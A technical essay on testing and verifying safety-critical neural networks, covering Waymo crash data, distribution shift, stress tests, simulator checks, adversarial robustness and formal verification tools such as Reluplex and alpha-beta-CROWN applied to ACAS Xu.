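When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. In September 2026 Waymo reported 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault. An earlier peer-reviewed study covered 56 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, it found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer crashes with pedestrians. The pedestrian figure was similar in September 2026, at 93 per cent over nearly five times the distance.

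The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, found a smaller but still large difference. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the IIHS counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

Chance can no longer plausibly explain the injury results. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about 185 instead of about 1,026. Serious-injury crashes are rarer, but the difference is still clear. Waymo's figures to March 2026 put the reduction at 47 crashes, or 94 per cent, which implies about three instead of 50. Because that count is so small, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 82 to 99 per cent, if the estimate for human drivers is right.

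The human crash rate is harder to establish. Waymo's results imply a benchmark of about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, while Kalra and Paddock's national figure is 0.77 reported injuries per million. Waymo's own rate of about 0.7 would show almost no advantage over the national figure, but that comparison would be unfair because national mileage includes motorways and quiet rural roads, while Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets. The size of the advantage therefore depends on which roads are compared and whether the same kinds of crash are counted. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 25 per cent of injuries and 60 per cent of crashes go unreported. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that data on driverless crashes are much harder to sort through than data on human ones.

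Averages across cities can hide local differences too. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as an exception to the IIHS result. Austin accounted for only 7 per cent of the miles in Waymo's analysis of five cities to March 2026. Even if Waymo's cars were no safer than people there, a reduction of 88 per cent in the other four cities would be enough to produce an overall reduction of 82 per cent. By July 2026 the public could ride in more than ten cities, so the published average doesn't directly describe the newer ones, just as a failure rate from a dry airport doesn't describe a snowy one.

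Even so, Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to show that they have had substantially fewer injury crashes than human drivers on comparable streets in the cities studied combined. The evidence also suggests fewer serious injuries, but the size of that reduction is less certain.

It is still unclear whether driverless cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 270 million miles. A fleet with no deaths over that distance would fall just short of showing, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate was no higher than theirs, and Waymo's September report gives no separate figure for deaths. The often-quoted requirement of 11 billion miles assumes that driverless cars improve on the human death rate by only 20 per cent, so fewer miles would be needed if they are much safer. If their true death rate were a tenth of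 the national one, a test of 435 million miles that allowed one death would have a 92 per cent chance of showing that they were safer than the national average. Waymo could reach that distance fairly soon, but a proper comparison would use the death rate on city streets, which may be lower than the national rate and would then require more miles.

Mileage is least informative about faults that affect many cars at once. Human drivers make their mistakes separately, but cars with the same software could all respond wrongly to the same power cut or flood. The miles driven before such an event are not independent trials of how the cars respond to it, because none of them has faced it yet.

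## Testing inputs unlike the training data

A system in service will eventually receive an input unlike anything in its tests. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. For example, a runway detector trained on summer pictures encounters it in its first winter. A held-out test set from the same collection contains no winter pictures either, so equal scores on it do not show that two networks will cope equally well with snow.

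### Fifty networks with the same score

Training depends partly on random numbers, which set the parameters' starting values and the order of the examples. Developers arbitrarily choose the seed, the number that starts this random sequence. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that score about equally well on held-out data.

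"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports how 80 image-recognition networks performed on two stress tests. Fifty were ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and differed only in their random seed. The other 30 were copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million images. Their final training on ImageNet differed only in the seed and in how the starting values were set. The first test, ImageNet-C, adds artificial corruptions to the standard test pictures, and the second, ObjectNet, contains new photographs of familiar kinds of object in varied settings and positions. The spread below is the standard deviation between networks, in percentage points.

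| Test | ResNet50 accuracy | Spread | BiT accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pictures | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Strong pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Strong contrast change | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Strong motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

If the pixelation scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 ResNet50s differ by about 11 points, compared with half a point on standard pictures. The standard score did not help identify the models that did best on corrupted pictures, because its correlations with the corruption scores were weak and statistically indistinguishable from zero. On ObjectNet, two ResNet50s gave different answers for 51 per cent of pictures, compared with 25 per cent for standard pictures of the same kinds of object. Some of that increase reflects lower accuracy, since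 two models that are both wrong can give different wrong answers.

D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, testing them on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. Accuracy varied more between versions on the new camera than on the standard test, and the new camera's smaller sample could not easily explain the difference (*p* = 0.007). Two versions had nearly identical calibration (the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies) on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. Their evidence from ten versions of a skin-condition classifier is weaker. Accuracy varied unusually widely between versions for one of four skin types (*p* = 0.03), but with four skin types tested, at least one such result would occur by chance about one time in nine.

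A held-out score is still a sound estimate of performance on similar pictures, but it doesn't measure how a model behaves on other pictures. Stress-test results apply only to the weights that were tested. If the runway team retrains its network with the same code and data but a new seed, it therefore has to run the stress tests again.

Retraining a network with different seeds also helps to diagnose a failure. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer network that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Using the ink improves any network's accuracy on those pictures, so a new seed won't help and the data have to change. If only some of the retrained networks fail, the data allow a better solution, but the training procedure doesn't favour it.

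Developers can sometimes supply that reason. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) used records of 85,432 men to predict survival ten years after treatment for prostate cancer. Two models trained on these data sometimes predicted better survival at a more advanced stage of cancer with everything else equal. The researchers asked clinicians which factors should only raise or only lower the prediction, and built the answers into training. This removed the inconsistencies without reducing performance. The same method is harder to apply to the runway finder because no single pixel represents snow, whereas cancer stage is a single number in the input.

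### Blur, noise and snow

Testers usually begin by altering pictures they already have, because the correct answers stay the same. The runway team might add fog, blur or glare at five strengths and plot the corner error against strength. A sudden jump in error is worrying if pilots can still find the runway easily at that strength. Passing shows only that the network can handle these alterations as programmed. Simulated snow that scatters white flecks over a picture doesn't bury the runway's markings, so passing that test is weak evidence that the network can handle real snow.

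The alterations also have to be unfamiliar to the model, which is now harder to arrange. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that the huge collections of pictures gathered from the web already contain the blur, noise and compression that ImageNet-C adds. A high score may therefore show only that the model was trained on similar distortions. They devised six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of smaller ones or covering it with patches of other pictures. One large network sorted 99.8 per cent of undistorted pictures correctly into 16 categories, but only 24.6 per cent of those with patches. It reached 67.4 per cent after training on the same distortions, so many of the patched pictures still contained enough information to be classified.

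Putting snow in the training set is the right way to make a runway finder handle snow. But a snow test then no longer measures how well the software handles conditions nobody foresaw, so the team should use a few kinds of corruption only for testing.

Testers can also search for the most harmful version of each alteration instead of using a typical one. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, did this within set limits for eleven alterations, testing networks that recognise cancer in tissue images. On their scale, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Scores were about 0.8 to 1.0 under blur, rotation, cropping and zoom, but fell to between 0.4 and 0.6 under noise, brightness changes and compression. Average settings would probably have lowered scores much less.

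### New airports and new cameras

Moving a system to a new site or sensor changes many things at once, including some that nobody thought to simulate. The usual test is to keep whole airports and camera models out of the training data and measure errors on them. Failures caused by such a move are easy to overlook because the images look normal to people and the errors cluster at one site.

A team without good records of where its images came from can group them by similarity and hold out a whole cluster for testing. When Yajnik and colleagues did this, average scores were 0.02 lower on one data set and 0.23 lower on another than with a random split. They attributed the larger drop to overlap in the original data, where images from the same patients and slides appeared in both the training and test sets. A team working with runway images would make the same mistake if it put frames from one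 landing approach in both sets.

The failure-free rule applies here too, with airports as the trials instead of landings. A system that does well at ten randomly chosen airports could still have trouble at about a quarter of all airports. Reducing that figure to 5 per cent requires good results at 59 randomly chosen airports, and extra landings at the first ten don't help.

### Searching a simulator for failures

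Fresh snow, low sun and failed edge lights rarely coincide at a real airport, so testers create such combinations in a simulator. Zheng and colleagues warn that a model's good benchmark score does not establish that the whole system fails safely under distribution shift. The simulator should therefore include the autopilot and the aircraft as well as the camera.

Random trials find rare combinations slowly. Suppose a failure requires particular values of five of the ten conditions in the runway table. If each condition has five possible values, a random combination includes all five harmful values once in 5⁵ = 3,125 trials on average. A search can be much faster if it uses the size of the error rather than only whether the test passed. Starting from any combination, it tries all 40 ways to change a single condition, keeps the change that increases the error most, and repeats. If each harmful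 value adds to the error, the search reaches the failure in five rounds, or 200 runs. If the error stays normal until all five values are present, the search does no better than random trials because the error doesn't show which changes help.

An unconstrained search for failures tends to find ones that occur under absurd conditions, such as hail from a clear sky. Adaptive stress testing addresses this by looking for likely sequences of events that end in failure. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) cites a 2015 paper that applied this method to airborne collision avoidance.

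When a search finds a failure, engineers get a specific scenario that they can replay and simplify until they find the cause. They can't treat the share of failed runs as a failure rate, because the search is designed to look for failures. When it finds none, the strength of that evidence depends on how well the search can find failures. Testers can check the search by planting a fault, for example by training a second network without any low-sun pictures, and seeing whether the search exposes it.

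### Checking the simulator

Results from a simulator are useful only if its situations occur in realistic proportions and develop as they would in real life. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, examined the proportions. They compared 1.97 million simulated records for VerticalCAS with a target distribution for each input, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

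*D = sum over all bins of P × ln(P / Q)*

Here *P* is the share of cases that should fall in a bin and *Q* is the share that does. *D* is zero for a perfect match. The researchers rate values below 0.05 as excellent and values of 0.5 or more as failing, though these are their own guidelines, not regulatory limits.

Suppose that 90 per cent of landings are in clear weather, 9 per cent in rain or dusk and 1 per cent in snow, while the simulator produces 50, 30 and 20 per cent. Then *D* is 0.39, which Stefani and colleagues would call poor. A simulator with 91 per cent clear weather, 9 per cent rain or dusk and no snow would get 0.08, which counts as good, because snow is so rare that its absence hardly affects the sum. The method gives empty bins a share of one in a million to avoid dividing by zero. Stefani and colleagues therefore also require at least one record in every bin, a check the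 second simulator would fail.

For VerticalCAS, the time until the two aircraft are closest matched its target distribution almost perfectly (*D* = 0.0002). The difference in altitude failed to match its target (*D* = 1.04) because the simulated aircraft were mostly within 500 feet of each other vertically, while the target spread up to 2,800 feet. On a second measure, Cramér's *V*, the match in altitude difference was rated "good" at 0.17.

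That second rating looks like an error. The paper defines *V* as √(χ²/*n*), where χ² is the usual statistic comparing observed with expected counts and *n* is the number of records. The published *V* for the time input is 0.0013, which would make χ² about 3 at most. With 100 bins, random variation alone would make χ² about 99. The researchers also report that χ² was large enough to reject even this input. An extra division by √99 would explain the discrepancy. Without that division, altitude would score about 1.7 and fail on both measures.

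The more serious limitation is that the targets are based on experts' assumptions. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that real encounters concentrate at small differences in altitude, so the fault may lie partly in the target rather than the simulation. They suggest using records of real air traffic instead. Their method also checks each input variable separately, so it would miss a simulator in which fog and strong crosswinds each occur at the right rate but too often together.

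*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a different comparison for checking that individual situations develop realistically, which is to replay logged training exercises in a new simulator and compare the aircraft's paths with those in the logs. The limits on the difference were 500 feet vertically and 2.5 nautical miles sideways, half the distances controllers must keep between aircraft. The logs came from the simulators at NATS's training college, so agreement shows that the new simulator matches the old ones, not that it matches real aircraft.

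A runway team could fly real approaches, recreate each one in the simulator with the same light and weather, and compare the network's errors on the real and simulated images. This would validate the simulator only for the conditions flown. The team can't use this method to check the simulator for conditions too rare or dangerous to fly, where it needs the simulator most.

### Small changes chosen to do harm

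The last test looks for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. They work because many small effects can add up. A very simple network might multiply each of 100,000 pixel values by either 0.001 or −0.001 and add the results. Moving every pixel value up or down by 0.01 at random typically shifts the total by about 0.003, because most of the effects cancel. If the pixels multiplied by 0.001 all go up and the others all go down, the total shifts by 1, over 300 times as much. Real networks aren't this simple, but an attacker with access to the parameters can calculate which direction is harmful for each pixel, change the pixels slightly in those directions, and repeat.

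In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020), an ordinary network classified 93.8 per cent of small photographs correctly. After an attack changed each pixel by at most about 3 per cent of its range, the network classified none correctly.

A network passes if the attack finds no small change to the picture that makes it fail, but a better attack might find one. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, note that researchers later broke many proposed defences. Only a proof can show that no small change to a given picture will make the network fail. For a runway finder that nobody is attacking, failing this test is less worrying than failing on blur, because natural noise rarely lines up with a network's weights. Failing this test matters more if someone could tamper with the camera feed.

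### Whether stability costs accuracy

Developers can make a network more stable by adversarial training, which attacks the network throughout training and teaches it the right answers for the altered pictures. In symbols, it looks for parameters θ that minimise the average of

*max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y; θ)*

where *x* is a picture, *y* its correct label and *δ* the alteration. Stability is a modest form of predictability, since anyone who knows a stable network's answer to one picture also knows its answer to all very similar ones. Tsipras and colleagues argue that it may come at an unavoidable cost in accuracy.

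Their argument uses an invented task, restated here as deciding whether a picture shows a runway. One strong cue, say painted markings, is either +1 or −1 and is right 95 per cent of the time. There are also 10,000 faint cues. Each is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 for runways or −0.03 for anything else. A single faint cue is right only 51 per cent of the time, but the average of all 10,000 is right 99.9 per cent of the time, so an accurate classifier will rely on them.

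An attacker who shifts every faint cue by 0.06 makes runways look like non-runways on all of them. The strong cue is far too large for such a shift to matter, so a classifier that uses only the markings is right 95 per cent of the time with or without an attack. No classifier can do much better than that on ordinary pictures and still withstand the attack:

1. An attacked runway with correct markings looks exactly like an ordinary non-runway with misleading markings.
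2. Non-runways and runways with misleading markings together make up 5 per cent of ordinary pictures. A classifier that is 99 per cent accurate overall can be wrong on at most a fifth of these.
3. It therefore gives the wrong answer to at least four-fifths of attacked pictures whose markings are correct. Its accuracy under attack is at most 0.2 × 95 per cent, or 19 per cent.

The conflict between accuracy and robustness is part of the task, so more training data would not remove it. Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training reduced accuracy on real image datasets when training data was plentiful, and *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) reported a trade-off across 18 ImageNet models.

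Yang and colleagues reply that real pictures differ from the invented task. They measured the distance between two pictures as the largest difference in any pixel value. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the two closest training pictures from different categories are 0.212 apart. The usual attack moves a picture by at most 0.031, so these two would not meet even if an attacker moved both towards each other. The same held for three other picture sets, apart from a few duplicates and very noisy pictures. A classifier that assigns each picture to the category with the nearest member would therefore be accurate and stable.

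This shows that such a classifier exists, but not that anyone can train it. The proof measures the distance to every picture that a category could contain, and developers have only a sample. The experiments by Yang and colleagues show how much this matters:

| Pictures | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Ordinary | 99.2% | 59.8% |
| Handwritten digits | Adversarial | 99.3% | 97.2% |
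| CIFAR-10 photographs | Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Adversarial | 83.5% | 43.5% |

Making networks stable did not reduce their accuracy on digits, but it reduced accuracy on photographs by ten points, and the photograph network still failed more than half the time under attack. The same network was about 93 per cent accurate under attack on its training pictures, so it was much less stable on new pictures than on those it had learned from. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also identifies the difficulty as extending stability to new pictures, and stresses the amount of training data.

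*VanillaBench* (2026) compares adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones of the same design and still finds a substantial loss of accuracy. One of the strongest on ImageNet is right on 78.8 per cent of ordinary pictures and 62.1 per cent under attack. Yang and colleagues have the stronger argument that common picture sets do not make this loss unavoidable, but developers who need stability on complicated pictures still lose accuracy today. A runway has simple geometry, so the runway finder might behave more like the networks trained on digits than those trained on photographs. The team would have to train it with and without adversarial training to find out.

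Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarially robust networks relied more on features that people notice, and hoped this would be a side benefit of robustness. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) argues that such networks do not necessarily categorize pictures as people do.

### Larger models and broader training

BiT was far more robust to image corruption than ResNet50, but it was both larger and trained on many more images. Later results suggest that the breadth of the training data matters more than the size of the network. Among the fourteen networks that Yajnik and colleagues tested, robustness stopped improving somewhere between 300 and 600 million parameters, and networks with over a billion did no better. The networks differed in many other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025)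 varied size more directly and found that enlarging ordinary classifiers made no difference on one shifted set of tissue images, while on satellite images only the first increase helped.

*Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) reports that increasing a model's size or pretraining it often reduces errors more in familiar conditions than in shifted ones. The model can improve in both conditions while the gap between its test score and its performance after a shift widens, making the test score a worse guide to that performance. Larger models may depend less on the random seed, though. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger language models with different seeds grew more alike late in training, while smaller ones did not.

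The best evidence of real progress comes from Li and colleagues, because their distortions were very unlikely to be in any model's training data. They compared 58 models with 19 people, who classified 11,400 pictures in total. On three of the six distortions, the best model and the best person did about equally well, and on the other three the best model was far ahead. A few years earlier, people had easily outperformed models on distorted pictures. The comparison depends on the choice of distortions, however, and people still beat every model on the strongest version of one of them.

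### Foreseeing the failures that remain

An assessor shown a picture of a snow-covered runway will naturally ask whether a person could find the runway. The answer is a good guide to the network's behaviour only if networks and people make mistakes on the same pictures. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) found that, on distorted pictures, people's errors resembled each other's more than they resembled any model's. Li and colleagues found that newer models were much more accurate than older ones, but their errors were no more like people's. Language models show a similar mismatch. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), they did best on mathematics and worst on questions about pictures, while people did the reverse.

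Both picture studies rely partly on a measure called error consistency, which can mislead:

*κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)*

"Agreement" here means that the person and the model are both right or both wrong. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that κ necessarily approaches 0 as a model's accuracy approaches 100 per cent. Suppose a person is right on 70 per cent of pictures and a model on 98 per cent, and the model fails only where the person also fails. They agree on 72 per cent of pictures and would agree on 69.2 per cent by chance, so κ is only 0.09. Yet an assessor could use the person's errors to foresee where the model might fail. Xu and colleagues also counted how often a person and a model gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On mildly distorted pictures, several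 models came close to matching people on this measure. There is therefore evidence that modern networks fail in ways unlike people, but it is weaker than the κ values suggest.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods that predict how well a model will perform on new pictures without the correct answers, for instance from the model's confidence. Across 1,444 models and 29 data sets that differed from the training data, most methods worked well for artificial corruptions but generally failed for natural shifts, such as a new location or a different way of collecting data. A team opening a new route therefore still has to collect and label pictures there.

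A more tolerant network gives correct answers more often, which makes its output easier to predict, but its failures can be harder to predict because testing reveals fewer of them. If one runway finder fails on 2 per cent of snowy approaches and another on 0.05 per cent, someone who always predicts a correct answer will be right more often about the second. But 2,000 snowy test approaches would produce about 40 failures from the first network, enough to look for a pattern, and about one from the second.

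## Proving properties of a trained network

Where an attack can only fail to find a harmful change to a picture, a verifier, which is a program that reasons about a network's arithmetic, can sometimes prove that none exists. Its user states a set of inputs *X* and a set of acceptable outputs *Y*, and asks for a proof that

*f(x) is in Y for every x in X*

For the runway finder, *X* might contain every picture that differs from one photograph by at most one brightness level in each pixel. *Y* might contain every answer that puts all four corners within two pixels of their true positions. With 100,000 pixels and three possible values for each, *X* contains 3¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ pictures, too many to test one by one.

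A verifier proves the property, finds a counterexample or runs out of time. It is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved, and *complete* if it always reaches an answer given enough time.

A verifier can find faults that testing misses, such as the one that made the toy network put a snowy runway on the wrong side of the picture. Suppose the network's designers require its output to be within 0.01 of the true position *p* for every position and every brightness *s*. The error is 10 × max(0, *s* − 0.9), which exceeds 0.01 when *s* exceeds 0.901. A complete verifier would therefore find a counterexample with *s* above 0.901, even though three test pictures had reached full neuron coverage without exposing the fault.

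### A proof by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, each anywhere from 0 to 1, and two units of the kind in the toy network, called ReLUs, where ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). The output is

*y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)*

and the property to prove is that *y* is never negative.

The cheapest method, interval bounds, tracks only the lowest and highest value that each quantity could have:

1. *x₁ + x₂* is between 0 and 2, and so is its ReLU.
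2. *x₁ − x₂* is between −1 and 1, so its ReLU is between 0 and 1.
3. *y* is therefore between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property. For *y* to equal −1, the first ReLU would have to be 0, which requires *x₁* = 0, and the second would have to be 1, which requires *x₁* = 1. Interval bounds do not account for both units receiving the same inputs.

Splitting the problem on the sign of *x₁ − x₂* solves this:

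- If *x₁* ≥ *x₂*, the second ReLU leaves its input unchanged, so *y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂*, which is at least 0.
- If *x₁* < *x₂*, the second ReLU gives 0, so *y = x₁ + x₂*, which is also at least 0.

Every input belongs to one of these cases, so the property holds for all of them.

### Up to 2ⁿ cases

The first ReLU needed no split because *x₁ + x₂* is never negative. A verifier only has to split on undecided units, those whose input could be either positive or negative. Each has two cases, so *n* undecided units can require checking up to 2ⁿ combinations. Ten units give 1,024 combinations, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

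Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so few computer scientists expect to find a method that is fast on every network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows this hardness by turning any 3-SAT problem, a standard kind of logic problem, into a question about a ReLU network.

However, a verifier can skip most of the combinations, because fixing one unit as active or inactive narrows the possible inputs of others. In networks with 300 ReLUs, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the units determined the rest. One property took about 37,000 splits per network, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations.

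A larger input set also makes the proof slower, because it leaves more units undecided. At one test point, Katz and colleagues proved in six seconds that the network's decision stayed the same when each input changed by up to 0.01. The proof took four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

### Constraint solving

Reluplex searches for a counterexample by treating the network as a list of equations and inequalities. The simplex method, long used to solve linear constraints, starts from a trial solution and repairs one violated constraint at a time. Reluplex extends this method to ReLUs by giving each unit one variable for its input and another for its output, and temporarily allowing the output variable to differ from the ReLU of the input variable.

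Suppose the solver searches the small network for an input that gives *y* = −0.1. The second ReLU's output must then be *x₁ + x₂ + 0.1*, but its input is only *x₁ − x₂*. Raising *x₁* to close the gap raises both sides equally, so the repair never succeeds. After several failed repairs of the same unit (five, in the published experiments), Reluplex splits it into two cases. If the unit is active, then *x₁ − x₂ = x₁ + x₂ + 0.1*, so *x₂* must be −0.05, which is outside its range. If it is inactive, *x₁ + x₂* must be −0.1, which is also impossible. So no input gives *y* = −0.1, and the same argument rules out every other negative value.

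Postponing the splits made verification much faster. Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple verification problems for collision-avoidance networks. Reluplex solved all eight, each in under two minutes, while none of the others solved more than three within four hours. Some of the same researchers later developed Reluplex into Marabou, a broader verification framework.

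### Bounds with branching

The most successful current tools start with bounds and split only when the bounds are too loose. α,β-CROWN, which a team led from the University of Illinois develops, encloses each undecided ReLU between straight lines instead of using a plain interval. In the small network, *z = x₁ − x₂* is between −1 and 1, and over that range ReLU(*z*) is never above the line (*z* + 1)/2. Therefore

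*y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 1/2 ≥ −1/2*

This improves the lower bound from −1 to −0.5 because the formula includes the inputs that the two units share. The new bound still doesn't prove the property, so the tool would split on the sign of *z*, after which the bound in each branch is exactly 0.

In a large network, the tool carries such lines through every layer and adjusts their slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible. It then splits undecided units, closes every branch whose bound proves the property and continues with the rest. Most of this work is multiplying large arrays of numbers, which graphics processors do quickly.

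For networks with few inputs, a verifier can divide the input ranges instead of the units. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 smaller problems, but doing the same for 100,000 pixels gives 2¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing uses the network's outputs without analysing its interior. To decide whether a picture contains a runway, it makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on them and takes the majority answer. The noise for each pixel is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

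If a fraction *p* of all possible noisy copies would get the answer "runway", then after any change of total size *d* to the original picture, the fraction is at least

*Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)*

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below *z*, and *d* is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. "Runway" keeps its majority as long as this fraction is above one half, which it is whenever

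*d < σ Φ⁻¹(p)*

The certificate is statistical because *p* can only be estimated from a sample of noisy copies. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and the network answers "runway" for all 10,000 noisy copies. Then, with 99.9 per cent confidence, *p* is at least 0.9993, which certifies the answer for changes up to *d* = 0.80. Getting the same answer for all of a million copies would raise the limit only to about 1.09.

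A limit of 0.80, spread evenly over 100,000 pixels, allows each pixel to change by only 0.0025, which is less than one brightness level out of 255. The certificate covers the majority vote rather than the original network, so an aircraft that relied on it would have to run the vote in flight. Voting on 10,000 copies of each frame, at ten frames a second, would take 100,000 network runs a second. The network also has to be accurate on noisy pictures. Smoothing is still attractive for very large networks because it works with any design, including those whose arithmetic is too complicated for a verifier to bound tightly.

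### How much verifiers can solve

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN won by solving 3,164 of them (94 per cent), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. A deliberately simple entry that used bounds without branching solved 46 per cent.

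| Networks | Parameters | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 80% |
| Indoor-object classifiers (MetaRoom) | 0.5–7.4 million | 100 | 99% |
| Photograph classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Photograph classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

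The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool solved every instance for the largest network, but some of those properties allowed only one pixel to change. The transformers were less than a thousandth of that size, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs, and their properties allowed every pixel to change. All 36 solved traffic-sign instances were counterexamples, and no tool proved any property of those networks.

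The designers of several benchmarks removed the easy cases, so these rates do not show how often a proof is possible for ordinary pictures. Ladner and colleagues give a more direct measure for classifiers trained to make proofs easier. When each pixel could change by up to 2/255 of its range, one network was right on 83.5 per cent of 10,000 small photographs and provably right on 66.0 per cent. When the permitted change was 8/255, a network trained for that size was right on 57.2 per cent and provably right on 35.5 per cent. The verifier ran out of time on only 1.3 per cent of pictures in the second case, so the main obstacle there was the network's instability rather than the difficulty of verification.

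Verifiers are also software and can give wrong answers. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, but the organisers can catch a false proof only if someone produces a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark's designers had excluded pictures for which a strong attack succeeded, so a tool that answered "proved" every time might also have received credit for all 200. ACT's proofs may be correct, but its score is weak evidence of that.

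The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 instances without a penalty. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An assessor needs evidence before trusting a verifier's code, as with any other code, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require tools to output each proof in a form that a separate program can check. An assessor would then have to trust only the checker, which could be much simpler than the verifier.

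### Replacing a collision-avoidance table

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is the best-known test case for these methods. It takes seven inputs: the distance and direction to an intruding aircraft, the intruder's heading, both speeds, the time until the two aircraft are at the same height, and the previous advisory. It scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

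The designers of an aircraft collision avoidance system calculated its scores in advance and stored them in a table. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the full table needed hundreds of gigabytes. A version with 180 times fewer entries still needed more than 2 gigabytes, while older avionics could hold about 120 megabytes. Julian and his colleagues trained a 2.4-megabyte neural network to reproduce the table.

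With ordinary training, a small error could change which advisory the network ranked first, because the best two often have nearly equal scores. Julian and colleagues gave extra weight to errors that made the best advisory look worse or the others look better. Where the table advised a turn, the network gave the same advisory in 90 to 94 per cent of cases, up from 72 to 74 per cent with ordinary training. In simulated encounters it did better than the table on most safety and operational measures. These results showed that the network worked well on average, but they did not rule out dangerous advice.

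To speed up the calculation, the developers later replaced the single network with 45 smaller ones, each covering one combination of previous advisory and time to equal height. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of an early prototype of these networks, including the following:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| With a distant and much slower intruder, the "clear of conflict" score stays below a limit | Proved for 41 networks; no answer for 4 |
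| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network; false for 35 |
| With an intruder directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks tested on each |
| With a nearby intruder approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | Proved for the one network tested |
| With a large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | No answer for the one network tested |
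| With a large vertical separation and a previous "weak left", the advisory is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | False for the one network tested |

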